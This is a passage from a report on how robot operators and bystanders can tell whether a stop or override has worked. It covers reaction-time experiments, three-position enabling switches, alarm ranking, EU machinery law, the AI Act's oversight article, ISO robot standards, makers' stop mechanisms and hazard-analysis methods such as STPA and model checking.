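| Watching it from 50 cm (Fukaya) | 0.61 s |
| Listening for it from 50 cm (Fukaya) | 0.89 s, excluding the starts people missed |
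| Reading, with a hand on the button (Fukaya) | 0.61 s |
| Reading, with the hand away from the button (Fukaya) | 0.92 s |

The main experiment tested nine people aged 64 to 75 and four aged 22 to 24 with a larger industrial arm. While reading numbers aloud, the older group took 0.38 seconds to respond by sight and 0.30 by touch, and the younger group took 0.31 and 0.23. Mental arithmetic widened the gap in responses by touch, with the older group taking 0.44 seconds and the younger group 0.29. Three of the older participants were about as fast as the younger ones, so age alone is a poor basis for choosing who should hold the stop control.

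In *A study of human performance*, Beauchamp (1989) tested five students and four industrial workers. The robot arm travelled further before they stopped it when the task was more demanding, the light was as dim as 10 lux, or the movement began at the edge of their vision. Light above 100 lux brought no further benefit.

Recent experiments with collaborative and mobile robots have focused more on how people feel than on how quickly they press a stop button. In *Effects of Robot Arm Design and Movement Speed During Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), 56 people worked with a robot arm in virtual reality and reported more surprise and fear at higher speeds. *Perceived Safety During Human-Robot Interaction with an Autonomous Mobile Robot* (2026) found that a mobile robot's speed and path mattered more than its height. Robots have changed since the 1980s, but human reflexes probably have not. A delivery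 robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel about 1.4 metres in the 0.92 seconds before the stop command was sent.

These times also underestimate how long a stranger in a restaurant would take, because the participants knew that the robot would misbehave and which button to press, and some had practised. A display can help people notice and decide faster, but no display makes it safe for a fast robot to depend on someone's reflexes.

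### The three-position enabling device

The enabling switch on a pendant, which the operator has to hold for the robot to move in manual mode, deals with surprise more directly, because the operator's hand is already on it. The usual modern type has three positions:

- **Released.** The robot stops.
- **Held in the middle.** The robot may move, but only in response to a separate command.
- **Squeezed hard.** The robot stops. Relaxing the grip back to the middle does not permit motion again until the operator has let go completely.

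The third position on an enabling switch is meant to stop the robot if the operator clenches in fright. A two-position switch stops it only when the operator lets go, so clenching would keep the robot enabled.

Experiments support parts of this reasoning. Fukaya found that people watching only for the robot to start responded in 0.39 seconds with a hand on the button and 0.72 seconds with the hand elsewhere, so a control already in the hand saves about a third of a second. Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2021), in *Expectable Motion Unit*, filmed 29 people doing a quiz on a tablet while a robot arm approached. They looked for signs of startle and surprise, including jerking shoulders, twitches, evasive movements and freezing, and saw the most at the first approach, which nobody expected. But they did not measure grip, so their results don't show how many people would let go, clench or do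 neither.

Someone who freezes with a steady grip holds the switch in its middle position, so the robot stays enabled. The switch therefore has to be combined with a low speed limit. Beauchamp recommended at most 17 centimetres per second for robots without such switches when people are nearby, but that figure does not establish how much faster a robot with one can safely move.

Slowing the arm does not prevent every startle either. Kirschner and colleagues programmed it to slow as it came closer and tested this with 11 more people. Signs of startle appeared in at most 5% of approaches that ended 15 centimetres or more from the tablet. When the arm came right up to the tablet, one of the two video raters saw signs of startle in 25% of approaches and the other in 50%, although the arm was then moving at only 3 centimetres per second.

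A related invention shows why devices that rely on reflexes need testing. Fukaya mounted a stop button on the robot's arm and had people keep a hand on it, expecting that an arm moving towards them would press the button against their palm. Instead, their hands rested on the arm and moved with it. They then pressed the button with their fingers, which was slightly faster than using a separate button but still a deliberate action. One participant found it tiring to keep their arm in place, which could also be a problem with an enabling switch.

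The enabling switch needs its own status message. If an operator clenches the switch and then relaxes their grip until it returns to the middle position, the robot will stay unresponsive, and the operator may think it is broken. A message such as "Grip too tight. Let go fully, then squeeze gently" would explain the cause and the remedy.

### One place, few words and no menus

The display should show the override state in one fixed place reserved for it. The obvious place is next to the stop control, because a person who presses the button has probably just looked at it. The evidence for this is indirect. Beauchamp's participants were slower to notice movements at the edge of vision, and people under load may miss whatever is outside their current focus. But a person stopping a nearby robot should be watching the robot, not the pendant, so the robot's body also needs a signal, and it must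 match the one on the pendant.

Where the button is matters less than keeping it in the same place. Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, timed 12 men moving a hand to stop buttons in ten positions. They reached a button 2.5 centimetres wide in 0.11 to 0.12 seconds on the front of the pendant and about 0.16 seconds on the top. Doubling the button's diameter from 1.3 centimetres saved between 0.002 and 0.017 seconds. The model in Helander and colleagues suggests a saving several times larger, perhaps because it doesn't account for how people hit a large, familiar target. Either way, these gains are small compared with the third of a second people lose when their hand is away from the button, or the much longer time they may spend looking for one in an unfamiliar place.

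Messages should be short, because stress mainly harms memory when there is a lot to remember, and should give the next action, because stress may make it harder to think of another approach. An example is "Stop not confirmed. Use red button on robot". A message can also be too short, like the bare number on the Strasbourg airliner's display. "Stopping" and "Stopped" differ by only a few letters but require opposite behaviour from someone waiting to approach, so "Still moving" and "Stopped" are better. Restart instructions can be longer, but the screen should reveal one step at a time and keep completed steps visible.

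Nothing should stand between a person and the stop, including a menu, a login or a confirmation. *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States* summarizes research suggesting that stressed people may choose without considering all their options. Even calm people take longer when they have more choices. Under a rule known as Hick's law, the time to choose among *n* equally likely options is roughly

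T = a + b log₂(n + 1),

where *a* covers seeing and moving, and *b* is often around 0.15 seconds. Going from one option to seven therefore adds about 0.3 seconds, or 45 centimetres of travel at 1.5 metres per second. The law describes simple, well-practised choices. A waiter searching an unfamiliar app has to read the labels, which can take many seconds.

The drawback of a one-touch stop is that operators can trigger it by accident. On a wheeled robot, this is mostly a nuisance. On a drone or a legged robot, the separate control for cutting power should be hard to hit by accident but not hidden in a menu.

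### Colour, sound and touch

Colour alone can fail colour-blind people and anyone in strong sunlight, so each state should also have a symbol and a word. For example, a solid square could mean "Stopped" and a triangle "May move". Designers can easily test this by viewing the screen in shades of grey, and any two states that then look alike need a further difference. Bystanders also need words or a picture because a shape may not be clear on its own, as the misread turn signals on the Texas robot suggest.

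A failed stop should have its own sound, because the operator is probably looking at the robot. The sound should play only when the robot has not confirmed a stop within the expected time, and never after a successful stop. Song and Wolfe (2026) tested warning sounds on people looking for hazards in dashcam videos. The sounds sped up responses when a hazard always followed. When hazards were rare and some warnings were false, the benefit disappeared, whether the warnings were right 80% or 50% of the time. A failed-stop sound that plays whenever the wireless link lags could lose its benefit in the same way.

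The choice of sound may also help operators notice an alarm. *Rough Auditory Alarms Mitigate Inattentional Deafness During Piloting-Like Task* (2026) tested harsh, fluttering alarms on people under a heavy workload. But factory noise or hearing protection can make even a well-designed alarm inaudible, and a bystander won't know what it means. A robot in a public place could play a recorded spoken warning instead, such as "Keep away. Robot may move".

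An operator who is looking elsewhere and cannot hear can still feel a signal. A physical button gives some feedback by moving and latching, although this was not enough to reassure the person who stopped the arm in the dance workshop. A hand-held station could also vibrate, but only when the safety controller confirms that the robot has stopped. If it vibrated at each press, it would repeat the mistake of the relief-valve light at Three Mile Island, which presented a command as if it were the result.

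Operators will probably learn no more than two vibration signals, such as one pulse for a confirmed stop and continuous buzzing for a failed one. *Human-robot collision predictor for flexible assembly* describes preliminary tests of vibration as a warning of a likely collision with a robot arm. A station that used vibration for both collision warnings and stop confirmations would confuse operators.

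Many touchscreens do not respond to gloved fingers, and thick gloves can keep operators from feeling a vibration, a button's click or the middle position of an enabling switch. Designers should test with the thickest gloves operators will wear and use a large raised button that people can hit with a palm.

### Ranking warnings by urgency

Every additional alarm makes the others harder to notice. In *Busy and confused?*, 60 people listened for a target tone, sometimes while performing a simulated flying task. With no other task, they missed 0.5% of the targets when there was one kind of tone, 1.1% with two and 24% with three. With three kinds of tone and a heavy workload, they missed 69%.

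These are laboratory tones, and with more distinctive sounds the jump might not come between two and three. The result is still a strong reason not to give each fault its own tone. The Predator's console used a single tone for every fault, which was no better because it did not distinguish a stopped engine from a lost satellite link. Aircraft designers commonly separate warnings that require immediate action from cautions and from information. A robot's control station could do the same with two sounds.

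| Urgency | Example | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | Stop not confirmed, or robot moving after a stop | Failed-stop sound, continuous vibration and a message in the fixed place |
| Act soon | Weak link, or low battery in the stop station | One short tone and a message elsewhere on the screen |
| For information | Delivery complete, or maintenance due | Text only |

Alarm rankings have to change with the situation. A low battery in a stop station can wait while the robot is parked, but it becomes urgent if that station is the only stop within reach of a moving robot. When one fault sets off several alarms, the screen should show the most urgent one and keep the rest in a list. If the software ranks alarms incorrectly, it could hide the real problem, so the failed-stop warning must always come first.

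An operator should be able to silence the alarm sound without clearing the message. Otherwise, an operator who clears the message to stop the sound also loses the warning that the robot may still be moving.

### Whether drills matter more

Practice may help more than any of these display rules. Of the 11 pilots who missed the alarm in the windshear landing, 8 had flown that landing first, and only 3 had already heard the alarm in the ordinary landing. *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit* therefore recommends training based on realistic cases. The robot arm in Kirschner and colleagues' experiment also startled people less after its first approach. Benford and colleagues suggest that people practise with the stop button in advance to learn how it feels.

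However, the pilots made their second landing in the same experiment, so the result does not show whether the benefit would last for months. Drills also cannot reach diners, patients or passers-by. They cannot make up for missing information either, because a well-drilled operator who sees a false "Stopped" will confidently do the wrong thing.

For someone whose job includes holding the stop control, regular drills probably matter more than details such as the button's exact position on the pendant. An accurate display and a stop that needs no menu matter more than drills. The design also affects how much drilling people need, since the three-button combination on AgiBot's X2 takes more practice than a single red button would.

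A useful drill would include a stop command that fails. The trainer could block the operator's first command so that the station shows "Stop not confirmed", while the robot is in a clear area and a second person holds a working emergency stop. The operator would then practise switching to another stop device instead of pressing the same button again. A legged robot should be in a protective frame for this drill, since a successful stop may make it fall.

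## What standards and laws require, and what current robots provide

Few rules require employers to run drills or designers to build better displays. Laws and standards specify much more about how a robot must stop than about what its operator must be able to see. They also cover factory robots far more thoroughly than robots in restaurants and homes.

### Binding law and voluntary standards

European machinery law states what a machine must achieve and leaves most technical details to voluntary standards. A standard gains legal weight when the EU lists it in its Official Journal as a harmonised standard. Authorities then presume that a machine built to the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. A manufacturer who takes another approach must show that the machine meets those requirements.

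| Rule | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Directive | Binding, through each country's own laws | Applies until 19 January 2027 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Binding, with the same text in every EU country | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| Human-oversight article of the EU AI Act | Binding for high-risk AI systems | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, with separate treatment for machinery |
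| ISO 10218:2025, for industrial robots | Voluntary | Published, and harmonised under the directive |
| ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance | Will be voluntary | Unfinished; a committee draft as of June 2026 |
| NASA's standard for people working with automated systems | Binding only where NASA applies it to a programme | In use |

The EU listed the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 under the old directive on 7 September 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. The directive had little more than four months left, and the regulation replaces it without a transition period. Manufacturers can keep using the standard after January, but it may not carry the same presumption of conformity under the regulation unless the EU lists it there too.

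Other standards may also be delayed. Cristal Standards' *Bringing Safety Thinking into the Digital Age* (2025) describes the slow revision of ISO 12100, the general risk assessment standard that other machine safety standards build on. In December 2025, the committees revising it were still debating how to handle AI, cybersecurity and remote software updates. Most committees for the other standards prefer to wait for the result before updating their own.

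The American version of ISO 10218, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, is also voluntary. According to The Robot Report, its first two parts adopt the two parts of the ISO standard, and a third will cover companies that use robot cells.

### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

Several of the regulation's requirements carry over from the directive and bear directly on the operator's five questions:

- A machine whose control modes call for different protective measures needs a selector that people can lock in each position. Each position has to be clearly identifiable and correspond to only one mode. Another method is acceptable if it restricts certain functions to certain operators.
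- On a machine with several control positions, using one must rule out using the others, except for their stops and emergency stops.
- A remote control for a mobile machine has to identify clearly which machine it controls.
- People must be able to recognise, see and quickly reach the emergency stop. Releasing it may permit a restart but must not cause one.
- The information needed to control the machine has to be unambiguous and easy to understand, without overloading the operator.

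The rule on control positions prevents two people from driving a robot at once and keeps every stop control available. But it does not require a station to show which station is in command. An operator whose joystick has stopped responding could still conclude that the robot is broken, just as the McCain's helmsman thought his steering had failed.

The regulation also requires machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that work at varying levels of autonomy to communicate their planned actions to operators comprehensibly, where relevant, including what they will do and why. This is the closest European machinery law comes to requiring mode awareness for robots that run on learned policies. However, "where relevant" leaves manufacturers a lot of discretion, and it is debatable whether a policy that stops learning before the robot is sold counts as self-evolving. Explaining why a robot will take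 an action is also harder than showing what it will do next, because a generated explanation may be wrong.

Another new requirement is that mobile machines that travel and work without constant human control must, where relevant, have a supervisory function. This function must give a remote supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning, and alert the supervisor to dangerous situations that call for intervention. The machine must not be able to operate unless the function is active.

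This requirement partly covers the fourth question, because a supervisor with an accurate view of the machine's movement can tell whether a stop worked. It sets no limit on how old the information may be and does not require the station to link it to a particular stop command. A frozen picture of a stationary robot would breach the accuracy requirement, but the supervisor might not realise that it was frozen.

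The regulation lets the supervisor start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position only while the supervisor can see its surroundings, directly or indirectly. This restriction is sensible for starting and moving the machine, but it would be unwise to apply it literally to stopping, because a supervisor who has lost the camera picture has more reason to stop the machine.

### Modes, stops and status in ISO 10218

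ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of ISO 10218, covers the robot itself. The second part covers complete robot applications and the cells that contain them. The main changes from the 2011 edition include new requirements for control modes.

ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* describes a mode selector much like the one in EU law, such as a switch whose key can be inserted and removed in each position. Access codes or another restricted method may replace the selector. A key switch at least shows the requested mode. Access codes give no such visible sign, so a robot that uses them depends entirely on its display to show the mode.

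The standard has separate clauses on status indication, restart and reset, and single point of control, the principle that only one station at a time can start motion. The second part covers local and remote control and the span of control of each emergency stop, according to the table of contents published by DIN, the German standards body. The robot's manufacturer therefore can't settle every question of command, and the company that installs several robots in one cell has to work out which station commands which robot and what each emergency stop button stops.

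Two other parts of the standard would help confirm a stop. A clause on monitored standstill covers a safety function that checks that a robot is not moving while its motors are still powered. A panel connected to this function could display "Not moving" based on a measurement. A mandatory annex covers measuring stopping time and distance. A designer could use the measured time to decide how long a station should wait before it displays "Stop not confirmed".

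The second part of the standard also lists default reliability levels for safety functions. The 2011 edition generally required Performance Level d for all of them, whereas the new one sets a level for each function. IBF Solutions gives these examples:

| Function | Default Performance Level | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | c | All hazardous functions of the machine cease |
| Protective stop | d | The hazardous functions covered by the protective device cease |
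| Enabling switch | d | A protective stop |
| Reduced speed | d | The robot moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second |

A designer may choose a different level after a more thorough risk assessment. The emergency stop has the lowest default in the table, probably because it is a backup that works only if somebody notices the danger, while a protective stop may be the only protection for someone who hasn't noticed it. Under IFA's guidance, the new default would also allow level c for monitoring the stop button's light.

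The current speed limit of 250 millimetres per second was already in force in the 1980s, when researchers timed people's reactions to robot arms.

ISO 10218 now also requires a normal stop, for use at the end of a shift, for example, which should halt the robot safely without dropping the load. According to IBF Solutions, one purpose is to keep people from using the emergency stop for routine shutdowns. The benefit depends partly on labelling, because a worker who can't tell the two controls apart will use whichever is closer. On AgiBot's X2, the limp state that follows an emergency stop is also a normal step in shutting down, so people could get used to treating it as an ordinary off switch.

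### Robots that have to balance

ISO 10218-1 covers workplaces that exclude the public, and does not apply to consumer products or to service robots in places open to the public. It also leaves out hazards from mounting a robot on a mobile platform. ISO's comparison with the Machinery Directive marks the directive's whole chapter on mobile machinery as "not covered". That chapter contains the rule that a remote control must identify the machine it controls, so a manufacturer cannot rely on ISO 10218-1 to meet that rule.

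BSI, the British standards body, says ISO 25785-1 was proposed because no ISO standard covered the particular hazards of balancing robots at industrial sites, where they were already working. The standard will apply to robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power, including two-legged, four-legged and balancing wheeled robots.

ISO lists ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, as a committee draft under consultation, which means that the experts responsible are still commenting on the text. Drafts normally go through a wider public enquiry before ISO publishes them. A company that advertises a humanoid as complying with ISO 25785-1 can therefore only mean a draft. According to DIN, a parallel project to adopt the standard in Europe began on 9 January 2026. A second part, on installing these robots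 in workplaces, is to follow.

The draft excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. A humanoid that someone always steers by remote control would be outside its scope, so buyers of one cannot assume that the standard's rules on stopping apply. The draft would apparently cover a humanoid that sometimes walks on its own, which would let the standard deal with handovers between a person and the software.

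The draft also covers only industrial sites that exclude the public or restrict its access. Neither it nor ISO 10218 would cover a humanoid dancing in a restaurant like the one in Cupertino. ISO cites ISO 13482, a standard for service robots, as an example of a standard that covers mobile robots outside industry. Research offers limited help in filling the gap. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety. It found less work on standards, which lagged behind the technology.

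### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires designers of high-risk AI systems to provide suitable interface tools so that people can oversee the systems effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and override its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The article also warns about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

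Article 14's reference to a safe state matters for robots because stopping the software that balances a humanoid could make it fall. But the article does not require the interface to show that the robot has reached a safe state.

The article's starting date changed in 2026. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). As Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains, the rules for high-risk systems now start on two dates:

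- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in sensitive areas such as biometrics, employment and education.
- 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that are subject to certain EU product safety laws.

Besides setting a later date, the amendment treats machinery separately. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery are in future to appear only in the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has to write them. The AI that moves an industrial robot may therefore never make the robot directly subject to Article 14, although the Commission could put similar requirements into machinery law. According to the European Parliament, the amendment also narrows the definition of a "safety component", so fewer AI systems may count as high-risk.

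A robot could still contain a stand-alone high-risk system. For example, if a humanoid receptionist identified visitors by their faces, the rules for biometric systems could apply from December 2027. The oversight required by those rules would concern the identification, so a person who could correct a misidentification might not be able to stop the robot's arms.

### NASA's rule and the count of 361 requirements

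NASA's standard requires an automated or robotic system to notify its operator whenever the mode of a safety-critical operation changes. European machinery law has no such rule. The rule would have helped on the MD-88 airliner whose autopilot disarmed its levelling-off function without the captain's knowledge. It is stronger than a requirement for a clearly labelled selector because it also applies when software changes the mode by itself.

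The rule covers only the change of mode, so someone who takes over a shift ten minutes later, or who misses the announcement during an emergency, needs a continuous display of the current mode. Another NASA requirement partly meets this need, since the system must provide its current state and a projection of its future state. NASA's example projection compares the remaining battery power with the distance still to travel and includes the uncertainty of the estimate.

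Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, quote both rules. They extracted 361 requirements for teams of people and robots from 14 sources, including ISO and NASA standards, US aviation rules and academic papers. They sorted the requirements into 21 subcategories, then tested the scheme on 448 more from 19 other sources.

| Subject | Of the first 361 | Of the further 448 |
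|---|---|---|
| Showing the system's status | 35 (9.7%) | 40 (8.9%) |
| Announcing mode changes | 10 (2.8%) | 6 (1.3%) |
| Override and shutdown | 11 (3.0%) | 4 (0.9%) |
| Starting, including restarts after a stop | 4 (1.1%) | 3 (0.7%) |
| Recovering from failures | 11 (3.0%) | 1 (0.2%) |

Mavridou and colleagues see the low numbers for override, restart and recovery as a real gap in how people specify robots. The second set of requirements suggests they may be right, since none of its 62 requirements for social and service robots concerned override or shutdown, although these are the robots that untrained people are most likely to encounter.

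Counting rules is a crude measure, though, because a single well-written rule can be more useful than several vague ones. Designers may also take their stop requirements from general machinery standards and see no need to repeat them in a document about teamwork. The researchers acknowledge that they used English-language sources and Western standards, and that aerospace may be overrepresented in the first set.

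None of the taxonomy's subcategories is devoted to confirming that a command took effect or to showing that a stop device is live. Individual requirements on these subjects may exist under system status or interface design, but a designer who uses the taxonomy as a checklist, as Mavridou and colleagues propose, would get no separate reminder about these two functions.

Some of the rules they collected would transfer well to robots. A US aviation regulation requires warnings to attract attention through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. The Federal Aviation Administration's design standard requires a system to show whether the person or the machine is expected to perform an operation at a given time. Showing this would help when a robot's software hands over to a remote operator, because each might otherwise wait for the other.

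### Which questions the rules leave open

| Operator's question | What the rules provide | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Which control mode is active? | EU law and ISO 10218 require identifiable selector positions. NASA requires notice of safety-critical mode changes | What the next input will do in the current mode |
| Who is in command? | EU law keeps two stations from controlling a machine at once. ISO 10218 has a clause on single-point-of-control | Whether each station must name the one in command |
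| Is this stop device live? | ISO 13850 requires measures against confusing live and dead buttons | Whether a wireless station must show that the machine is receiving its signal, which IEC 62745 leaves optional |
| Did the stop take effect? | The Machinery Regulation requires accurate information about movement for supervisors of some autonomous machines | Whether a station must confirm each stop, and how quickly |
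| Can the robot move again? | EU law and ISO standards separate reset from restart | Whether a robot that is merely waiting must look different from one that is stopped |

The gap is largest for the fourth question. The law requires an emergency stop to work, but it has no general requirement for the control station to report that it worked. This made sense when the button was on the machine and the person pressing it could see the result, but it makes less sense for a robot two streets away. The supervisory function helps only with autonomous mobile machines. A general rule could require a remote station to show, within the robot's measured stopping time plus a small allowance, whether the safety controller has confirmed the stop.

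The second question is easier to answer, because a machine that already prevents two stations from taking control at the same time must track which one has it. Displaying that station's name usually requires only software.

The United States has recently treated command of robots as a matter of national security. *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’*, a Newsweek story republished by ChinaTechNews (2026), reports that in late July the Trump administration announced restrictions on new Chinese-made humanoid and four-legged robots. Officials warned that foreign adversaries could remotely interfere with such robots. Keeping out an unauthorised commander is a different problem from showing an authorised operator who is in command, but a display of the active station would help with both if the intruder could not alter it.

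### What makers' documents describe

Current robots differ in where people can stop them and what the robots do afterwards. The table compares three legged robots with a Universal Robots arm, which represents more established factory practice.

| Robot | How a person stops it | What it does | What can indicate the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Dynamics Spot | A stop program registered with the robot, for example on a control station | Cuts motor power at once, or tries to sit down first | Reports of motor power and body speed |
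| AgiBot X2 | Three buttons together on the remote, or an app button followed by a confirmation | Its joints go limp and it collapses | The collapse, for anyone who can see it |
| Rainbow Robotics RBQ | A button on its rear, or a stop command in the app | After the button, its legs resist movement and it may settle to the ground | Its posture, although a fall or a low battery can also stop it |
| Universal Robots arm | An emergency stop button | Stops and loses motor power | A red light ring, which also comes on while the arm is slowing, and separate outputs that report movement |

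Spot and the Universal Robots arm come closest to providing what's needed to answer the fourth question for a person who can't see the robot. Both can separately report that a stop is in force and whether the robot is moving, but someone still has to combine these signals into one message.

The 35-kilogram X2 falls over when stopped. This gives people nearby a much clearer sign than any light, but it could injure them. The RBQ stops more gently, which is safer for people beside it but harder to interpret.

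The RBQ's separate command for standing up fits well with the EU rule on restarting. It is less clear that the X2's reset complies, because it also moves the joints. AgiBot could argue that moving into a posture is not the same as restarting the robot's work, but the movement could still injure someone with a hand under the robot.

Indications of who is in command are harder to compare. The X2 ranks its control stations, which resolves conflicts but does not show who is in command. The green ring on a Universal Robots arm does not show who started the program or from where.

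### Reasons for stops on remotes and in apps

Manufacturers have sensible reasons to put a stop on a remote or in an app. A remote lets someone stop a humanoid without reaching between its moving arms. An app costs almost nothing to add, and the confirmation step in AgiBot's app helps prevent an accidental tap from making the robot collapse. A large button on the body of a robot that entertains the public would also tempt children to press it.

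These reasons justify offering a remote stop, but not relying on it alone. The person in danger may not have the remote, and a phone may be locked or disconnected. A legged robot can carry a physical button, as the RBQ does, and the RBQ's softer stop makes an accidental press less harmful. If a maker worries about accidental presses, making the robot's response safer seems better than making the stop harder to reach.

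Satyress, a Californian company, is developing ThreeHalves, a robot for wildfires and other hazardous sites. It has a humanoid upper body on four legs, stands more than six feet tall and can carry chainsaws. According to the Newsweek story, the company says on its website that fail-safe brakes and pin locks should immobilise the robot if a system fails, and that piercing its shared air reservoirs should also stop it. The company also says the robot would have trouble with ordinary doorways and can't turn around in some narrow hallways.

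It is good practice to tell the public how to stop or escape a dangerous machine, including details such as its turning circle that few users would think to ask about. But piercing a reservoir is a last resort, because it would require a tool and put a person within reach of the robot. It cannot replace a button that anyone can press in one action. Advice on a website also won't reach a firefighter who first encounters the robot in smoke. The most important instruction, such as where to find the stop button, should be on the robot's body, in letters readable from outside its reach.

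## Testing whether operators understand the override status

A manufacturer can follow all these rules and still sell a robot that operators think has stopped when it hasn't. Designers can find many such misunderstandings by analyzing the design on paper before there is a robot to test. This analysis also shows which faults to stage later in tests with people.

### Tracing unsafe commands to wrong beliefs

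System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method developed by Nancy Leveson of MIT. Older methods focus mainly on parts that fail. According to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), STPA also covers unsafe interactions between parts that work correctly. The transfer of steering on the John S. McCain was such an interaction, since the ship's logs showed no malfunction.

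STPA treats both people and software as controllers. In slides on the method, Thomas (2018) explains that a controller forms beliefs about a machine from feedback and other information, then chooses actions based on those beliefs. A sensible operator with a wrong belief can therefore give a dangerous command.

*System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapts STPA to machines that people and automated controllers operate together. It uses the Boeing 777's autopilot to show how analysts can identify inappropriate feedback and write requirements that prevent mode confusion. One example doesn't show how many mode confusions analysts would miss in a new design.

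Thomas (2019) divides STPA into four steps. For a delivery robot with a remote stop, they could go as follows:

1. **Define the purpose.** The loss to prevent is an injury. One hazard is that the robot moves while somebody within its reach believes it will stay still.
2. **Model the control structure.** The analysts draw the operator, the remote, the task software, the safety controller and the motors, with arrows for commands and feedback. Beside the operator they list the beliefs that matter, which are the answers to the five questions about mode, command, the stop device, the stop's effect and restarting.
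3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** The analysts consider four ways in which each command could be unsafe, as in the table below.
4. **Identify loss scenarios.** They work out how each unsafe action could come about, including what could make the operator hold the wrong belief.

| How an action can be unsafe | Example | Wrong belief behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Not taken when needed | The operator doesn't try a second stop device | The first stop worked |
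| Taken when it creates a hazard | The operator presses "Resume" while a colleague is clearing a wheel | The robot is in manual mode and won't drive off |
| Taken too early, too late or in the wrong order | The operator tries a dead remote before using the button on the robot | The remote is live |
| Ended too soon or continued too long | The operator keeps the joystick pushed forward | Another station is in command |

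*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* lists common reasons for an operator's unsafe actions. Feedback may be missing, delayed or unclear, the operator may misunderstand how the system behaves, or the written procedures may be wrong. In the first row of the table, the remote might display "Stopped" as soon as it sends the command, which leads to a requirement that "Stopped" appear only after the safety controller confirms the stop. The remote might also display a speed measured before the robot started moving, which leads to a requirement that old readings expire.

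Other methods of analysis can lead to similar requirements. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) prompts analysts to think of deviations by applying guide words such as "other than" to descriptions of how people use a robot. For a robot that helps patients stand up, one hazard was that it might keep moving after failing to switch to a safe mode. The recommendations included a regular heartbeat from the robot to the medical staff's control panel. This heartbeat runs in the opposite direction from the one used to stop a robot, and it lets the panel detect when its information is out of date.

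A quicker check is to compare sketches of the screens with the list in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), which recommends that displays show the current mode, how the system works in that mode, the system's goals, and the conditions that would trigger a change to another mode. For example, a screen that shows only "Connected" leaves out all four.

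### Searching for sequences in which beliefs and robot diverge

STPA depends on analysts thinking of the right scenarios. Model checking instead automatically searches every sequence of events that a simplified model allows. To look for mode confusion, analysts write one model of the robot and another of what the user believes about it. A program then searches for a sequence after which the robot behaves differently from what the user expects. If it finds one, it prints it as a "counterexample".

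For an invented delivery robot, a counterexample might look like this:

| Event | What the robot does | What the operator believes |
|---|---|---|
| The robot starts a delivery | Drives | It is driving |
| The operator presses "Stop", but the command is lost | Keeps driving | It is stopping |
| The robot reaches a closed door | Waits | It has stopped and will stay still until a reset |
| Someone opens the door | Drives on | It cannot move |

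The operator's belief is wrong from the second event, but the robot appears to confirm it at the third. Testers might never combine a lost command with a closed door, whereas the search will if the model includes both. If the designers change the remote to display "Stop not confirmed" after the second event, they can update the model of the user's beliefs to match and run the search again.

Bredereke and Lankenau had to simplify their model of the wheelchair before they could search it. They reduced the speed range of −42 to 84 centimetres per second to three values (standing still, slow and fast) and kept only the closest obstacle in the chair's path. One search still covered roughly 100,000 states and 300,000 transitions.

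Their final search found no confusions, but they had removed some of the earlier ones by changing the model of the user. They corrected Lankenau's belief about the wheels and made his expectations account for the limits of his vision. The proof therefore holds only for a user who has Lankenau's knowledge and remembers it. The model also has only one human controller and one automated controller, so a robot with several control stations would need a more elaborate model.

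A maker could base the user's model on the robot's training material, which Bredereke and Lankenau expect to be relevant to most users. But people forget what they rarely use. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, describes a method by Javaux that starts with everything an operator needs to know and lets the rarely used parts degrade. This method seems well suited to emergency stops and resets, which an operator may not use for months.

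Model checking can also test a display without a model of the user. Bolton and colleagues describe a check that an infusion pump was delivering medicine if, and only if, the top line of its screen showed one of three messages. The search found that pressing a function key during delivery could replace the message with another one. For a robot, a similar rule could be

AG (screen = "Stopped" ⇒ stop held and speed = 0),

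where AG means "in every state the model can reach". Because messages take time to arrive, a realistic rule would let the screen lag by a stated amount, and designers would have to decide how much lag is safe.

One ambiguity in a specification can cause many problems. In *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, Byrnes and Sturton (2019) found 23 transitions in a vehicle's specification that did not fully determine its behaviour, and traced them to three major ambiguities. They also found 52 transitions that broke at least one rule about communicating the vehicle's state to the driver.

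The search cannot find problems in parts of the system that the model leaves out. If the model has no relay computer between station and robot, the search won't reveal a "Connected" status that reflects only the link to the relay. Adding parts makes the number of states grow so fast that the computer may run out of time or memory. Bolton and colleagues also caution that a display that breaks a rule won't necessarily confuse people. Designers also have to test the display with people, because they may not notice it even if it follows every rule.

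### Freezing the display and asking questions

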